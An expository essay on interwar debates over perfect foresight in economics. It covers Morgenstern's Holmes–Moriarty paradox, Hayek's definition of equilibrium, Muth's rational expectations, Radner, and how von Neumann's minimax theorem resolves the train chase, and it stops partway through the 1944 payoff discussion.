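# Perfect foresight paradoxes in interwar economics and the prediction of rational agents

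## The assumption of perfect foresight in economics before 1935

Perfect foresight is the assumption that every person foresees all relevant future events, including what everyone else will do. Economists of the 1920s and early 1930s relied on it when they tried to describe an economy in which people plan months or years ahead and all their plans succeed. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern objected, in 1928 and again in 1935, that the assumption contradicts itself as soon as two people each foresee the other. He also doubted that anyone could publish a correct forecast of an economy whose members read forecasts. Economists and mathematicians have responded to him ever since, and the same difficulties have appeared in AI safety research, where the agents that have to predict one another may be computer programs.

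### Why equilibrium came to need foresight

An economy is in equilibrium when nobody has reason to change plans, given what the others do. The older meaning was closer to physics. Glasner (2020), in *Hayek, Hicks, Radner and four equilibrium concepts*, describes how the classical economists pictured a system at rest, in which the same quantities change hands at the same prices until an outside change, such as in population or technology, disturbs them. This fit poorly with saving and investment, which people undertake largely because they expect prices and quantities to change. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras rebuilt the theory around individuals who choose what is best for them. Equilibrium could then mean that everyone chooses as well as possible and every planned purchase meets a planned sale.

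Walras described how prices could balance supply and demand in all markets at once, which economists call general equilibrium. He imagined that someone calls out a price for each good and traders declare how much they would buy or sell at it. The price rises where demand exceeds supply and falls where supply exceeds demand, until every market balances. In 1883 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand pointed out that if people trade before the markets balance, their holdings change, and nobody can predict where the process will end.

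Donzelli (2010), in *Hicks on Walrasian Equilibrium in the 1930s and Beyond*, traces Walras's corrections through the successive editions of his treatise. In the second edition, of 1889, Walras ruled out all trade until prices had settled. In the fourth, of 1900, he extended the ban to production by supposing that people exchange only tickets while prices are still moving. As a result, adjustment took no time. Time passed only between one settlement and the next, and a machine ordered in one period came into use in the following one. Vilfredo Pareto, Walras's successor at Lausanne, had reached the same position a few years earlier. He divided time into periods, placed an equilibrium at the start of each, and called this the method of successive equilibria.

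In a model where every price is known before anyone trades, nobody needs to forecast next year's prices to trade today's goods. But the value of a machine depends on future prices, which are not yet known. Suppose a farmer plants an orchard because he expects apples to be expensive in ten years, while a cider maker builds a press because she expects them to be cheap. Both may be choosing sensibly given their expectations, but whatever happens to the price of apples, at least one of them will regret the choice. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*, a post on Glasner's blog Uneasy Money, explains the general point that plans over time rest on expected prices and can all succeed only if people expect the same prices.

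Theorists could avoid this problem by assuming that nothing ever changes, so that people who expect today's prices to continue are right. They could also assume that people can trade today for delivery at every future date, at known prices, though economists did not properly develop that model until the 1950s. Otherwise, they had to assume explicitly that people foresee future prices.

### Knight, Hayek and Hicks

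The American economist Frank Knight examined the assumption of perfect foresight because he wanted to explain profit. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) started from the fact that entrepreneurs hire labour and rent land at rates agreed in advance, and sell the product afterwards. If they all knew what the product would sell for, they would bid against each other for labour and land until costs equalled receipts. Profits and losses therefore arise from wrong guesses. Change alone does not create profit, because if all changes followed laws that everybody knew, everybody would allow for them and profit would vanish. Perfect competition therefore presupposes what Knight called "practical omniscience" in every member of the system, and he said that he had assumed an unchanging economy in earlier chapters only because people in such an economy know the future.

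Knight's omniscient people know all the possibilities and the exact probability of each, but they need not foresee particular events. A shipping company that knows it loses one cargo in fifty can enter the loss as a fixed cost alongside coal and wages. Knight did not think that anyone was omniscient. He made the assumption so that he could then drop it and see what changed, and most of his book is about people who have only partial knowledge and act on opinions.

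Friedrich Hayek, in Vienna, came to the question of foresight through monetary theory. In a German article of 1928 he asked what function price differences between dates serve, a question he believed nobody had analysed before. Glasner's *Hayek and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Uneasy Money, 2017) treats that article as his first explanation of intertemporal equilibrium, or equilibrium over time. In this theory, wheat this year and wheat next year are two goods with two prices, much like wheat in Vienna and wheat in Trieste. Hayek concluded, to the annoyance of people who wanted central banks to hold the price level steady, that prices have to fall when production improves in every branch, and that keeping them up disturbs the equilibrium. Producers who foresee the fall have already built it into their plans. The theory thus assumes that people correctly expect later prices. The Swedes Gunnar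 Myrdal, in 1927, and Erik Lindahl, in 1929, developed the idea at about the same time, and Glasner gives all three equal credit.

By 1933 Hayek was more explicit. In a lecture later published in English as *Price Expectations, Monetary Disturbances and Malinvestments* (1939), he remarked that economists of his generation were trying to extend pure equilibrium theory to "dynamic" phenomena such as booms and slumps. He argued that this required assuming that everyone foresees the future correctly, including both outside events and the behaviour of everyone they expect to deal with. Hayek was replying to criticism by Myrdal, and *Hayek's Epistemic Theory of Industrial Fluctuations* traces a direct line from the lecture to his better-known 1937 paper, in which he separated correct foresight from perfect foresight.

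The early Hayek had not yet separated the claim that foresight brings equilibrium about from the weaker claim that "equilibrium" is only the name for a state in which expectations happen to be right. Glasner once met Hayek and heard him regret that the 1928 article had gone untranslated because something in it had dissatisfied him. Glasner could no longer remember what it was, but guesses that it was this ambiguity. His guess is plausible, though it rests on a half-remembered conversation.

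In England, John Hicks went furthest in making perfect foresight a condition of equilibrium. Hicks (1933), in *Gleichgewicht und Konjunktur* ("Equilibrium and the Cycle"), began with Pareto's definition of equilibrium, which he thought deliberately ambiguous. It could describe a single moment of settlement or a market that goes on from day to day. Hicks preferred the second reading because it left room for production that takes time. Donzelli shows that, under this reading, the equations held only for a stationary economy, one with no net saving. This made them a poor starting point for studying the business cycle. For a changing economy, Hicks replaced stationarity with perfect foresight, so an economy is out of equilibrium if its members misjudge the future.

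Knight attached the assumption of perfect foresight to perfect competition, while Hayek and Hicks attached it to equilibrium. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Knight's "perfect competition" already includes the result that price equals cost, and Hicks would have said that such an economy was in equilibrium. A market with thousands of small sellers who are all mistaken about next year is still competitive in the ordinary sense, which is consistent with Knight's argument.

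The more important difference between Knight's and Hayek's versions of the assumption is what people are supposed to foresee. Knight's examples are changes that follow laws, and knowing the odds is enough. Knowing such things about harvests and shipwrecks does not change them. Hayek's 1933 version also requires people to foresee the conduct of others, who are foreseeing theirs at the same time. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, recalled that the assumption first drew attention in the theory of risk, through Knight, and soon afterwards in the theory of duopoly, a market with two sellers. The circularity is obvious in a duopoly, because each seller's most profitable output depends on the other's, but it is easier to miss with thousands of sellers. Morgenstern's *Perfect foresight and economic equilibrium* (1976), the English version of his 1935 essay, attacks the stronger assumption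 that people foresee one another's conduct.

### Ideas for describing prediction

Most of the terms needed to state the difficulty with perfect foresight exactly came after the dispute began. The theory of computation took shape in 1936, and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, in 1944.

A player's **best reply** is the choice that serves them best, given the opponent's choice or the odds of each choice the opponent might make. If two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road and one keeps to the right, the other's best reply is to keep to the right as well.

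In a game, an **equilibrium** is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others'. When two drivers approach each other, it is an equilibrium for both to keep right, and also for both to keep left. In either equilibrium, each driver correctly expects what the other will do, but a driver cannot work out from the theory alone which equilibrium to expect.

Some games have no equilibrium of this plain kind. Suppose Anna and Ben each put down a coin. Anna wins a penny from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a penny from Anna if they differ. This is a **zero-sum game**, because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If Ben is going to show heads, Anna's best reply is heads, but then Ben's best reply is tails, and so on without end. The players can escape this cycle with a **mixed strategy**, a rule that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities.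 If Ben shows heads with probability *p*, Anna's average gain is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, from heads and 1 − 2*p* from tails. The two are equal only when *p* is one half. So if Ben tosses his coin, Anna gains nothing from knowing his rule, and the same is true for Ben if Anna tosses hers. Both tossing is therefore an equilibrium, in which each player can foresee only the other's odds, just as Knight's shipping company had only odds to go on.

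A private prediction is one that the people it concerns never learn of, while a public prediction is announced to them, so they may act on it. A **reaction function** gives the outcome of each possible public prediction. For example, if a ministry announces a high price for next year's wheat, farmers sow more, and the bigger harvest pushes the price down. The actual price might be 150 minus half the announced price.

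A **fixed point** is a value that a function returns unchanged. For a reaction function, it is a public prediction that comes true. Here it is 100, since 150 minus half of 100 is 100. Now suppose the ministry publishes no forecast and farmers sow expecting last year's price of 120. The price will be 90. An economist who predicts this privately will be right, but if he publishes his forecast, farmers will sow less and the price will be 105. If he publishes 100 instead, the price will be 100, although it would have been 90 had he published nothing.

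Not every reaction function has a fixed point. If a traffic office can announce only "the bridge will be jammed" or "the bridge will be clear", drivers may stay away after the first announcement and crowd onto the bridge after the second, making both false. Brouwer's theorem, a topological result that economists applied to published forecasts in 1954, gives conditions that guarantee a fixed point.

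A function is **computable** if some program finishes with the correct value for every input. Finding the next prime above a given number is computable because a program can test each number in turn, and the search always ends because there are infinitely many primes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is not computable. This matters for prediction because one way to predict a program is to run it, and if that program starts by running its predictor, neither may ever finish.

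### Two separate problems

The children's coin game and the ministry's wheat price pose different problems, though writers on foresight have often treated them as one. Anna tries to work out what Ben will do, Ben tries to work out what she will conclude, and each wants the other to be wrong. This problem of predicting an opponent who predicts you arises even when neither person announces anything, and a player with a fixed habit is the easiest to beat.

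The ministry's difficulty is that it must announce its prediction to the people it concerns. The farmers need no theory of the ministry, because they just read the number and sow. They do not want the forecast to fail, and most of them would be better off if it were right. The ministry has to know the farmers' reaction function and find a number that will still be correct after it is published, if there is one. A proof that such a number exists does not help Anna find it. A mixed strategy, such as tossing a coin, would not help either, because the forecast's readers want to know what wheat will cost.

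Real cases can combine the two. When a central bank announces the exchange rate it expects in six months, currency traders react to the figure as the farmers do. They also ask why the bank published that figure, since the bank has its own reserves at stake and knows they are asking.

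## Morgenstern's thought experiment and Hayek's reply

Morgenstern built his attack on perfect foresight around a train chase from "The Final Problem", Arthur Conan Doyle's 1893 detective story. He used it first in his 1928 book on economic forecasting, parts of which appeared in English as *Excerpts from 'Wirtschaftsprognose'* (2012), and again in the 1935 essay. Sherlock Holmes leaves London for Dover by train, pursued by the criminal Professor Moriarty. Holmes has seen Moriarty at the station, knows how clever he is, and expects him to hire a faster special train and wait at Dover. So Holmes gets off at the stop on the way, Canterbury in Conan Doyle's version, and Moriarty goes on to Dover and misses him.

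Holmes escapes because he thinks one step further than Moriarty. Morgenstern asked what would happen if Moriarty were even cleverer. Moriarty would foresee that Holmes will get off at Canterbury, and would stop there too. Holmes would foresee that and stay on the train to Dover, so Moriarty would also go to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern suggested that the two men might think so much that neither could act, or that the weaker mind would surrender at Victoria Station because the journey would be unnecessary.

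### Three premises that cannot all be true

The argument needs three premises:

1. Each man correctly foresees where the other will get off.
2. Each man makes his best reply to what he foresees.
3. Their interests are opposed. Moriarty wants to be at the same station as Holmes, and Holmes wants to be at a different one.

With two men and two stations there are only four possible outcomes, so it is easy to check them all.

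| Holmes gets off at | Moriarty gets off at | Who has failed to make his best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | Holmes, who foresees Moriarty at Dover and should choose Canterbury |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | Holmes, who foresees Moriarty at Canterbury and should choose Dover |
| Canterbury | Dover | Moriarty, who foresees Holmes at Canterbury and should stop there |
| Dover | Canterbury | Moriarty, who foresees Holmes at Dover and should go there |

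If premises 1 and 3 are true, premise 2 is false in every row. More intelligence would not help either man, because these four outcomes are the only possible ones.

The table does not show which premise to give up. Dropping the first gives Conan Doyle's story, in which Moriarty guesses wrong, and dropping the second gives a Holmes who knows that Moriarty is waiting at Dover and gets off there anyway. The argument also has an unstated premise, that each man settles on one definite station, which the other can then foresee. Game theorists gave up this premise in 1944 by letting each man leave his choice to chance, and Glasner notes in *A Tale of Two Syntheses* (Uneasy Money) that Morgenstern reconsidered the paradox as a result.

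Morgenstern put the difficulty less exactly. He described an "endless chain" of guesses about guesses, which only an arbitrary resolution could break. Holmes might decide on Dover for no reason, for example. But Morgenstern added that a man with perfect foresight would foresee the resolution too, so the paradox would remain. This reply is good, but it depends on the table, not the chain. An endless chain of reasoning is a practical problem for people with limited time to decide, but it need not involve a contradiction. The distinction matters because some chains of guesses about guesses converge.

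### What people would have to know

Holmes and Moriarty each have to foresee one thing, but Morgenstern argued in the rest of the 1935 essay that people in an economy in equilibrium would have to foresee nearly everything, because in general equilibrium theory every price depends on every other. A baker who wants to know what bread will cost next year needs to know the price of flour, which depends on the harvest, shipping rates and what other bakers plan to buy. Each of these depends on further prices and plans, with no obvious place to stop.

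Morgenstern concluded that the theory was about "demi-gods", not ordinary people. He also thought that assuming some limited kind of foresight instead would fail. The theorist would have to state the limits very precisely, and they would turn out so narrow that the economy would lose the full rationality the assumption was meant to secure.

The assumption of perfect foresight is circular in another way. If an economist assumes that people can trace the effects of a bad harvest through all the other prices, he must also assume that they already know the complete economic theory he is trying to develop. But that theory is supposed to explain prices by what people do, and what they do would now depend on their knowing it.

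Morgenstern suggested a remedy from logic, Bertrand Russell's theory of types. Russell had found that "the set of all sets that do not contain themselves" leads to a contradiction, because it would contain itself if and only if it did not. He removed the contradiction by sorting statements and sets into ranks and letting each refer only to lower ranks. Forecasts can be ranked in the same way. A forecast of the weather has the lowest rank, a forecast of someone else's weather forecast has the next, and so on.

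This ranking may not help much. If Holmes's forecast covers Moriarty's, it has the higher rank, and then Moriarty's forecast cannot cover Holmes's. The ranking removes the contradiction by forbidding mutual foresight, so it doesn't help an economist who wants everyone to foresee everyone else. It does fit the original story quite well, since Holmes is one rank above Moriarty there.

Morgenstern narrowed the problem by setting aside the outside observer, who predicts an economy without taking part in it. Suppose a stationmaster knows both men so well that he can tell Holmes will get off at Canterbury and Moriarty will go on to Dover. If he keeps this to himself, he can be right, and nothing in the table rules this out. The paradox therefore implies that the two men cannot both predict their behaviour while each acts on his prediction, not that their behaviour is unpredictable. An observer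 who publishes his forecast is in a different position, and Morgenstern's 1928 case against such forecasts led to the proofs of 1954.

He also distinguished technical foreseeability, whether the means exist to foresee an event, from effective foresight, whether a given person does foresee it. A sailor without a tide table may run aground even though the tides are foreseeable. Equilibrium depends on what people effectively foresee, so showing that next year's prices follow some law would not be enough to show that anybody's plans will succeed.

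### From two opponents to a whole economy

The weakest part of Morgenstern's argument is his view that the paradox applies to economic life in general. He claimed that examples could be drawn from everywhere, and that the problem gets worse when more than two people are involved, as they are in exchange.

Suppose Holmes is travelling with his friend Watson instead. They have lost each other in the crowd at Victoria, are sitting in different carriages, and must each choose a station without speaking. Both want to meet. Only the third premise has changed. If both get off at Canterbury, or both at Dover, each has foreseen the other correctly and neither would rather be at the other station. The other two outcomes fail because each man would rather be where the other is. Mutual perfect foresight is therefore consistent here, but, as with the two drivers on the unmarked road, the premises don't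 determine which of the two outcomes occurs. Deciding to go where Watson goes doesn't help Holmes if Watson is thinking the same thing. If they have always met at Canterbury before, that would probably settle it, but this is knowledge about Watson's habits and does not follow from assuming that both are rational.

Opposed interests do not always produce a contradiction either. Suppose two owners of mineral springs sell the same water in the same town and have no costs. The price in pence is 120 minus the total number of bottles they bring to market, so each would like the other to sell less. If one owner sells *r* bottles and the other sells *q*, the second earns *q*(120 − *q* − *r*) pence, which is highest when *q* is half of 120 − *r*. In Morgenstern's chain of reasoning, an owner who expects his rival to sell 60 bottles sells 30. The rival foresees this and sells 45. The first owner foresees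 that and sells 37.5, to which the reply is 41.25, and so on. The chain never ends, but the quantities approach 40 bottles each. If each owner expects the other to sell 40 and sells 40 himself, both are right and neither has reason to change. The train story has no such point because its replies repeat in a cycle.

With many people, the contradiction often disappears for another reason. In the wheat market described earlier, farmers who all expect a price of 100 all turn out to be right. Farmers want a high price and millers want a low one, but no single farmer can noticeably move the price. So no farmer can learn what the millers expect and then make it false, as Holmes does to Moriarty. Each person needs to foresee the price, but can ignore what any particular stranger foresees about him.

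Morgenstern objected to this too, arguing that perfect foresight turns competition into monopoly. In the ordinary competitive model people treat the price as given, but somebody who foresees everything must also foresee the small effect of his own sales on the price and the response of every rival. At 40 bottles each, the owners of the two springs earn 1,600 pence apiece. If each sold only 30, the price would be 60 and each would earn 1,800, which is what a single owner of both springs would choose. Owners who foresaw every consequence of lowering the price for each other might well settle on 30.

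Foresight alone does not secure the monopoly outcome, though. An owner who foresees that his rival will sell 30 bottles does best to sell 45, which earns him 2,025 pence and leaves the rival with 1,350. He will keep to 30 only if he expects the rival to punish him later for selling more, or if they have a contract. An owner's awareness of his own influence on the price also matters less as the number of sellers grows. With 119 springs, each owner making his best reply to the others sells one bottle, and the price is one penny, close to the production cost of zero. So perfect foresight makes monopoly possible in some markets, but not inevitable.

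Morgenstern's objection is still partly right. Economists treat large markets as harmless because they assume from the start that nobody acts strategically, not because this follows from people's foresight. Johnson (2006), in *Paradoxes of Perfect Foresight in General Equilibrium Theory*, makes a related complaint about treating the same good at different dates as different goods, which he says artificially excludes strategic behaviour. A wage dispute between one employer and one union is much more like the train example than the wheat market, and a theory of the whole economy has to cover it too.

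One imagined case is enough to refute a universal claim if the case is otherwise consistent. The train story therefore refutes the idea that a theorist may always assume that everyone foresees what everyone else will do and acts on it, and the story of Holmes and Watson refutes Morgenstern's claim that this assumption always fails. We cannot learn from either story whether wage disputes or wheat markets are more common, or whether real people ever reason more than a step or two into each other's plans, which is a matter for experiments.

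### Hayek's definition

Hayek knew Morgenstern's work well. Morgenstern had succeeded him as director of the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research when Hayek left for London in 1931. In a November 1936 address, published the next year as "Economics and Knowledge", Hayek remarked that the relation between equilibrium and foresight had recently been "somewhat hotly debated", with a footnote referring to Morgenstern's essay. The historian Carlo Zappia suggests that the essay prompted the address, and Glasner follows him. The footnote makes that likely, though Hayek also had many reasons of his own and never discusses the train example.

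Hayek began with a single person, whose actions are in equilibrium if they are all parts of one plan. The plan may fail, for example because the person is wrong about the weather, but one can always imagine events under which it would have worked. With several people, there may be no events under which all their plans would work. Their plans must rest on the same expected external events, and each plan must contain exactly the actions that the others are counting on. If a builder counts on a delivery that the supplier does not intend to make, their plans cannot both succeed under any external events.

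Hayek thought that economists had missed this because they spoke loosely of "data", things given, without asking to whom they were given. The facts an economist knows about an economy can differ from what each person in it believes. He therefore distinguished two ways plans can go wrong, using housing as an example. Suppose brickmakers are making bricks, plumbers are preparing pipes, and families are saving, all for a thousand houses. If a flood unexpectedly destroys the bricks, the plans are upset from outside, and there was an equilibrium until then. But if the families have saved enough for only six hundred houses, somebody is bound to be disappointed whatever happens outside, so there was no equilibrium to begin with.

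In reply to Morgenstern, Hayek wrote that correct foresight is "the defining characteristic of a state of equilibrium", not a precondition for arriving at it. Equilibrium means that people base their plans on what the others in fact intend to do, and on the same external facts. So nobody needs to foresee everything, or the indefinite future. Equilibrium lasts as long as expectations prove right on the points that matter to people's decisions.

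Hayek then asked which points those are, and his answer addresses Morgenstern's claim that foresight must cover everything. A person needs to be right only about what he is bound to find out while carrying out his plan. A baker has to be right about the price of flour because he will learn it when he buys some, but he can be wrong all his life about how much it rained in Hungary if nobody tells him. Hayek accepted the odd consequence that an equilibrium may exist only because some people never learn things that would make them change their plans. For example, a farmer who doesn't know there is oil under his field can be in equilibrium growing turnips. Hayek acknowledged that such an equilibrium is not the best possible arrangement.

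In the train example, Holmes plans to be where Moriarty is not, and Moriarty plans to be where Holmes is. Their plans are incompatible, so they are not in equilibrium by Hayek's definition, and one of them will be disappointed. Glasner argues that the two men cannot have correct foresight because their game has no equilibrium, and that it is a mistake to conclude that equilibrium is impossible because people lack such foresight. He thinks Morgenstern mistook a tautology about what must be true in equilibrium for a claim about what causes it.

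Glasner says that a single encounter between Holmes and Moriarty has no equilibrium, and that mixed strategies, in which each man chooses at random with set probabilities, provide one only if they meet repeatedly. In his post on Uneasy Money he is more careful, saying that the single game has no equilibrium if neither man can use a mixed strategy. Whether it makes sense to randomize in a single encounter is a question for the game theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944.

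Morgenstern's reading was understandable, since Hicks and Hayek himself had built the stronger assumption into equilibrium as late as 1933. Morgenstern ended his discussion of the train by asking whether the theory of equilibrium had any proven connection with foresight. Hayek replied that the two are connected by definition, so there is nothing to prove. This later account of equilibrium was better than the one Morgenstern had attacked.

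It also had a drawback, which Hayek acknowledged. If equilibrium means that people's expectations are right, then it is true by definition that people with correct expectations are in equilibrium. The more interesting claim is that economies tend towards equilibrium, meaning that people's expectations become more correct over time. Hayek regarded this claim as empirical and believed it was broadly true, but he admitted that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about when and how it happens. Even if the external facts stay constant, people keep revising their plans as they learn about one another. He saw no reason why the revisions should ever end, and in the case of Holmes and Moriarty they never would.

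Economists usually got around the gap by assuming a perfect market, in which everybody learns of every event at once. Hayek complained that this let the all-knowing "economic man" return through the back door. He and Morgenstern both rejected this figure, but they disagreed over whether equilibrium theory needed him.

### Rational expectations

The American economist John Muth gave the weaker notion a testable form. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Morgenstern had thought it absurd to require that people know the theory that explains them. Muth took something close to that requirement as his hypothesis, and said that existing models of economic change did not assume enough rationality.

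Muth's claim is weaker than it seems, which removes most of the absurdity. He said that business people's expectations, given the same information, tend to scatter around the theory's prediction. He did not say that they solve equations, predict perfectly, or all expect the same thing. He called such expectations "rational", and admitted that the word might lead readers to take a description for advice.

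His simplest model is a market for a crop that nobody can store. Measure every quantity as a deviation from its equilibrium value. Buyers take −β*p* when the price is *p*. Farmers, who must sow before they know the price, produce γ*p*ᵉ + *u*, where *p*ᵉ is the price they expect and *u* is the effect of the weather. The market clears when the two are equal, which gives

*p* = −(γ/β)*p*ᵉ − *u*/β.

The weather averages out to zero, so the theory predicts an average price of −(γ/β)*p*ᵉ. If farmers expect what the theory predicts, then *p*ᵉ = −(γ/β)*p*ᵉ. Since β and γ are positive, the only solution is *p*ᵉ = 0, so farmers expect the equilibrium price. This expected price is a fixed point of the market's response to expectations. In the wheat market above, where γ/β is one half, farmers expect the equilibrium price of 100.

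The rival account was the cobweb model, in which farmers expect last year's price. In the wheat market, farmers who expect 120 get 90. The next year they expect 90 and get 105, and then they expect 105 and get 97.5. Their forecasts alternate between too high and too low, but they never notice the pattern. Muth argued that anyone who understood the market better than the farmers could profit by speculating, running a farm, or selling forecasts, and that such opportunities should disappear once the farmers' average expectation is right.

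Individual farmers may still be wrong. If half of them expect a price of 90 and the other half expect 110, they sow as much in total as if all had expected 100, and the price is 100 on average. Hayek had asked in a footnote whether equilibrium requires every individual to be right or only that their errors cancel. He inclined to the first answer but allowed that the second might be useful. Muth's hypothesis corresponds to the second. It depends on the errors being more or less unrelated to one another, and Muth said that the model needs changing if they are strongly correlated. This could happen if everybody in the market read the same mistaken newsletter.

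He also showed that rational expectations can take the form of a simple rule. If some shocks to supply are permanent, as when a new technique spreads, the best forecast is a weighted average of past prices. In the wheat market, last year's price would have a weight of two thirds, the price of the year before two ninths, and each earlier price a third of the weight of the one after it. A farmer could follow this rule without knowing any economics, but the weights depend on β and γ, and a farmer who uses the wrong ones will make systematic errors.

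Muth supposed that competition would favour producers with rational expectations. In *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, Stephen DeCanio objects that this works only if the benefit of better forecasts exceeds the cost and difficulty of making them, and that Muth described no way for producers to improve their forecasts other than calculating them from full knowledge of the market. So the gap Hayek had pointed out, between defining correct expectations and explaining how people come to have them, remained.

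Muth's evidence was favourable but indirect. Surveys had found that the average expectation in an industry was more accurate than simple extrapolation, though firms differed a good deal, and that expectations usually understated the changes that followed. Muth pointed out that forecasts which are right on average would also understate changes, because they leave out the unpredictable part. The cobweb model conflicts with this finding, since it implies that farmers generally expect prices to rise when they are about to fall. The evidence therefore favours Muth's hypothesis over the cobweb model, which is a crude rival, but it does not establish that farmers' expectations equal the theory's predictions. Muth himself claimed agreement with the data only "as a first approximation".

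One of his three formal claims is that a public prediction, in the sense of Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 paper, will have no substantial effect on the economy unless it contains inside information, because firms already expect what the forecaster would tell them. If the ministry announces 100 to farmers who already expect 100, the announcement has no effect.

Muth applied his idea to the price of a single good. In the 1970s Robert Lucas, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace extended it to whole economies. Glasner objects, on Uneasy Money, that they turned a condition for equilibrium, which may or may not be met, into a postulate that guarantees equilibrium. All the plans in these models fit together because the economist assumes they do. This is a fair description of at least the simplest models. If Glasner is right, macroeconomists had brought back, under a more plausible-sounding name, the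 assumption that Morgenstern attacked.

### Radner's equilibrium of plans

The economist Roy Radner came closer to what Hayek had described. He started from the theory of complete markets that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu developed in the 1950s, in which people trade everything in advance, for every date and every possible turn of events. Glasner's example is a contract for an ice cream to be delivered in Washington at 2 p.m. on July 4, only if the temperature is above 90 degrees. Trading everything in advance removes the need to foresee prices, but everyone who will ever trade has to be there at the start, which Glasner considers no less extreme than perfect foresight.

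Radner (1972), in *Existence of Equilibrium of Plans, Prices, and Price Expectations*, considered markets that open one after another, none of them complete, where people must form expectations about prices in markets that have not yet opened. He required traders to associate the same future prices with the same future events, but let them disagree about how probable the events are. A farmer and a miller might both expect wheat to cost 80 after a good harvest and 130 after a bad one, while the farmer thinks a bad harvest unlikely and the miller thinks the two equally likely. Their plans can still fit together whichever harvest comes, even though neither has foreseen it, so Radner's condition requires far less than the foresight of demi-gods.

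Glasner regards this as a technically sophisticated version of Hayek's equilibrium, though he has found no evidence that Hayek influenced Radner. Muth's references include neither Hayek nor Morgenstern. Correct foresight and rational expectations are similar ideas, but I know of no evidence that the later one came from reading about the earlier one.

Radner called his own approach "perfect foresight", which has not helped to keep the two notions distinct. Glasner's one reservation about the approach is that Radner described equilibrium in terms of traders' ability to predict prices, whereas Hayek's definition requires only that their expectations agree and turn out right, even if by luck. In 1987 Radner himself wrote that his approach seemed to require of traders "a capacity for imagination and computation far beyond what is realistic", and he recommended that economists also study traders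 who are less than fully rational.

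## How game theory answered Holmes and Moriarty in 1944

### Morgenstern's route to von Neumann

In 1928, the year Morgenstern published his book on forecasting, the Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann published a theorem about parlour games that also solves the train chase. He had presented it to a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926. According to Leonard (2006), *From Chess to Catastrophe*, von Neumann then did very little work on games for over a decade.

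Morgenstern heard of the theorem by accident. According to MacTutor's *Oskar Morgenstern*, an online biography, his 1935 essay led to an invitation to speak to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists. The mathematician Karl Menger then asked him to repeat the talk at Menger's colloquium, where the mathematician Eduard Čech told him that von Neumann had treated similar questions. Morgenstern meant to read von Neumann's paper, but he was running his institute amid civil unrest and never found the time.

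Morgenstern was visiting American universities when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. The new authorities barred him from teaching in Vienna, and he accepted a post at Princeton, partly because von Neumann worked nearby at the Institute for Advanced Study. The two men met in February 1939. Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, describes how Morgenstern explained to von Neumann that neither Holmes nor Moriarty could settle the chase by out-thinking the other. Morgenstern and von Neumann planned a pamphlet of about a hundred pages, but the manuscript they finished at the end of 1942 became *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which has more than six hundred.

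Leonard doubts that von Neumann returned to game theory only because of Morgenstern. Von Neumann came from a Jewish family in Budapest, and in his letters of 1939 and 1940 he often wrote about alliances, war and how Europe could become stable again. Leonard traces the book's long treatment of coalitions to these worries. That seems right for games with many players, but von Neumann had had the two-player theory since 1928 and only needed somebody to bring him a problem like Morgenstern's.

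### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann first simplified games by defining a strategy as a complete plan, fixed in advance, for every situation that could come up. Even chess then reduces to one choice by each player, made without knowing the other's. Holmes and Moriarty already face such a choice, since each picks a station without seeing the other pick.

Suppose the first player has choices numbered *i*, the second has choices numbered *j*, and the second pays the first an amount *a*ᵢⱼ. A cautious first player finds the worst result that could follow each choice and takes the choice whose worst result is best. This gives the largest amount he can guarantee himself, the "max-min". In the same way, the second player can find the smallest amount to which he can be sure of limiting the first, the "min-max". In the coin game between Anna and Ben, Anna can guarantee only that she loses no more than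 a penny, and Ben can guarantee only that she wins no more than a penny. The max-min is therefore −1 and the min-max is +1, and the result within that range depends on who guesses better.

Now let the players choose at random. The first takes choice *i* with probability *x*ᵢ, the second takes *j* with probability *y*ⱼ, and the first player's average gain is

*E*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ,

summed over all *i* and *j*. Von Neumann proved that in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many choices the gap closes:

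max over *x* of [min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

The game has a value, *v*. The first player can choose odds that guarantee him an average of at least *v* whatever the second does, and the second can choose odds that keep the first player's average to at most *v* whatever the first does. For Anna and Ben, *v* is zero.

The equation can also be read as a statement about foresight. The left side is what the first player gets if his opponent learns his odds before choosing, and the right side is what he gets if he learns his opponent's odds before choosing. Since the two are equal, a player who chooses the right odds loses nothing when his opponent foresees them. The six-page proof relies implicitly on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

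Von Neumann had described the players' situation as "inherently circular", much as Morgenstern did, but he concluded from his theorem that "it makes no difference which of the two players is the better psychologist". Morgenstern had asked what would happen if Moriarty were cleverer. If von Neumann was right, nothing would change. The French mathematician Émile Borel, who had studied such games before von Neumann, disagreed. He thought that good card players win by working out what odds their opponents are using. Both can be right, because a player can gain a good deal from reading an opponent, but only if that opponent isn't using the best odds.

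### The payoffs and the odds

The 1944 book assigns the following payoffs to Moriarty. Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | Holmes stays on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If they meet, Moriarty kills Holmes and gets 100. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty is in Dover, Holmes is alive but still in England, and Moriarty gets 0. If Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, Holmes escapes to the Continent and Moriarty loses 50.

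Without randomizing, Moriarty can guarantee himself a payoff of only 0, by going to Dover. Holmes cannot be sure of holding him below 100, since Moriarty may be waiting at either station.

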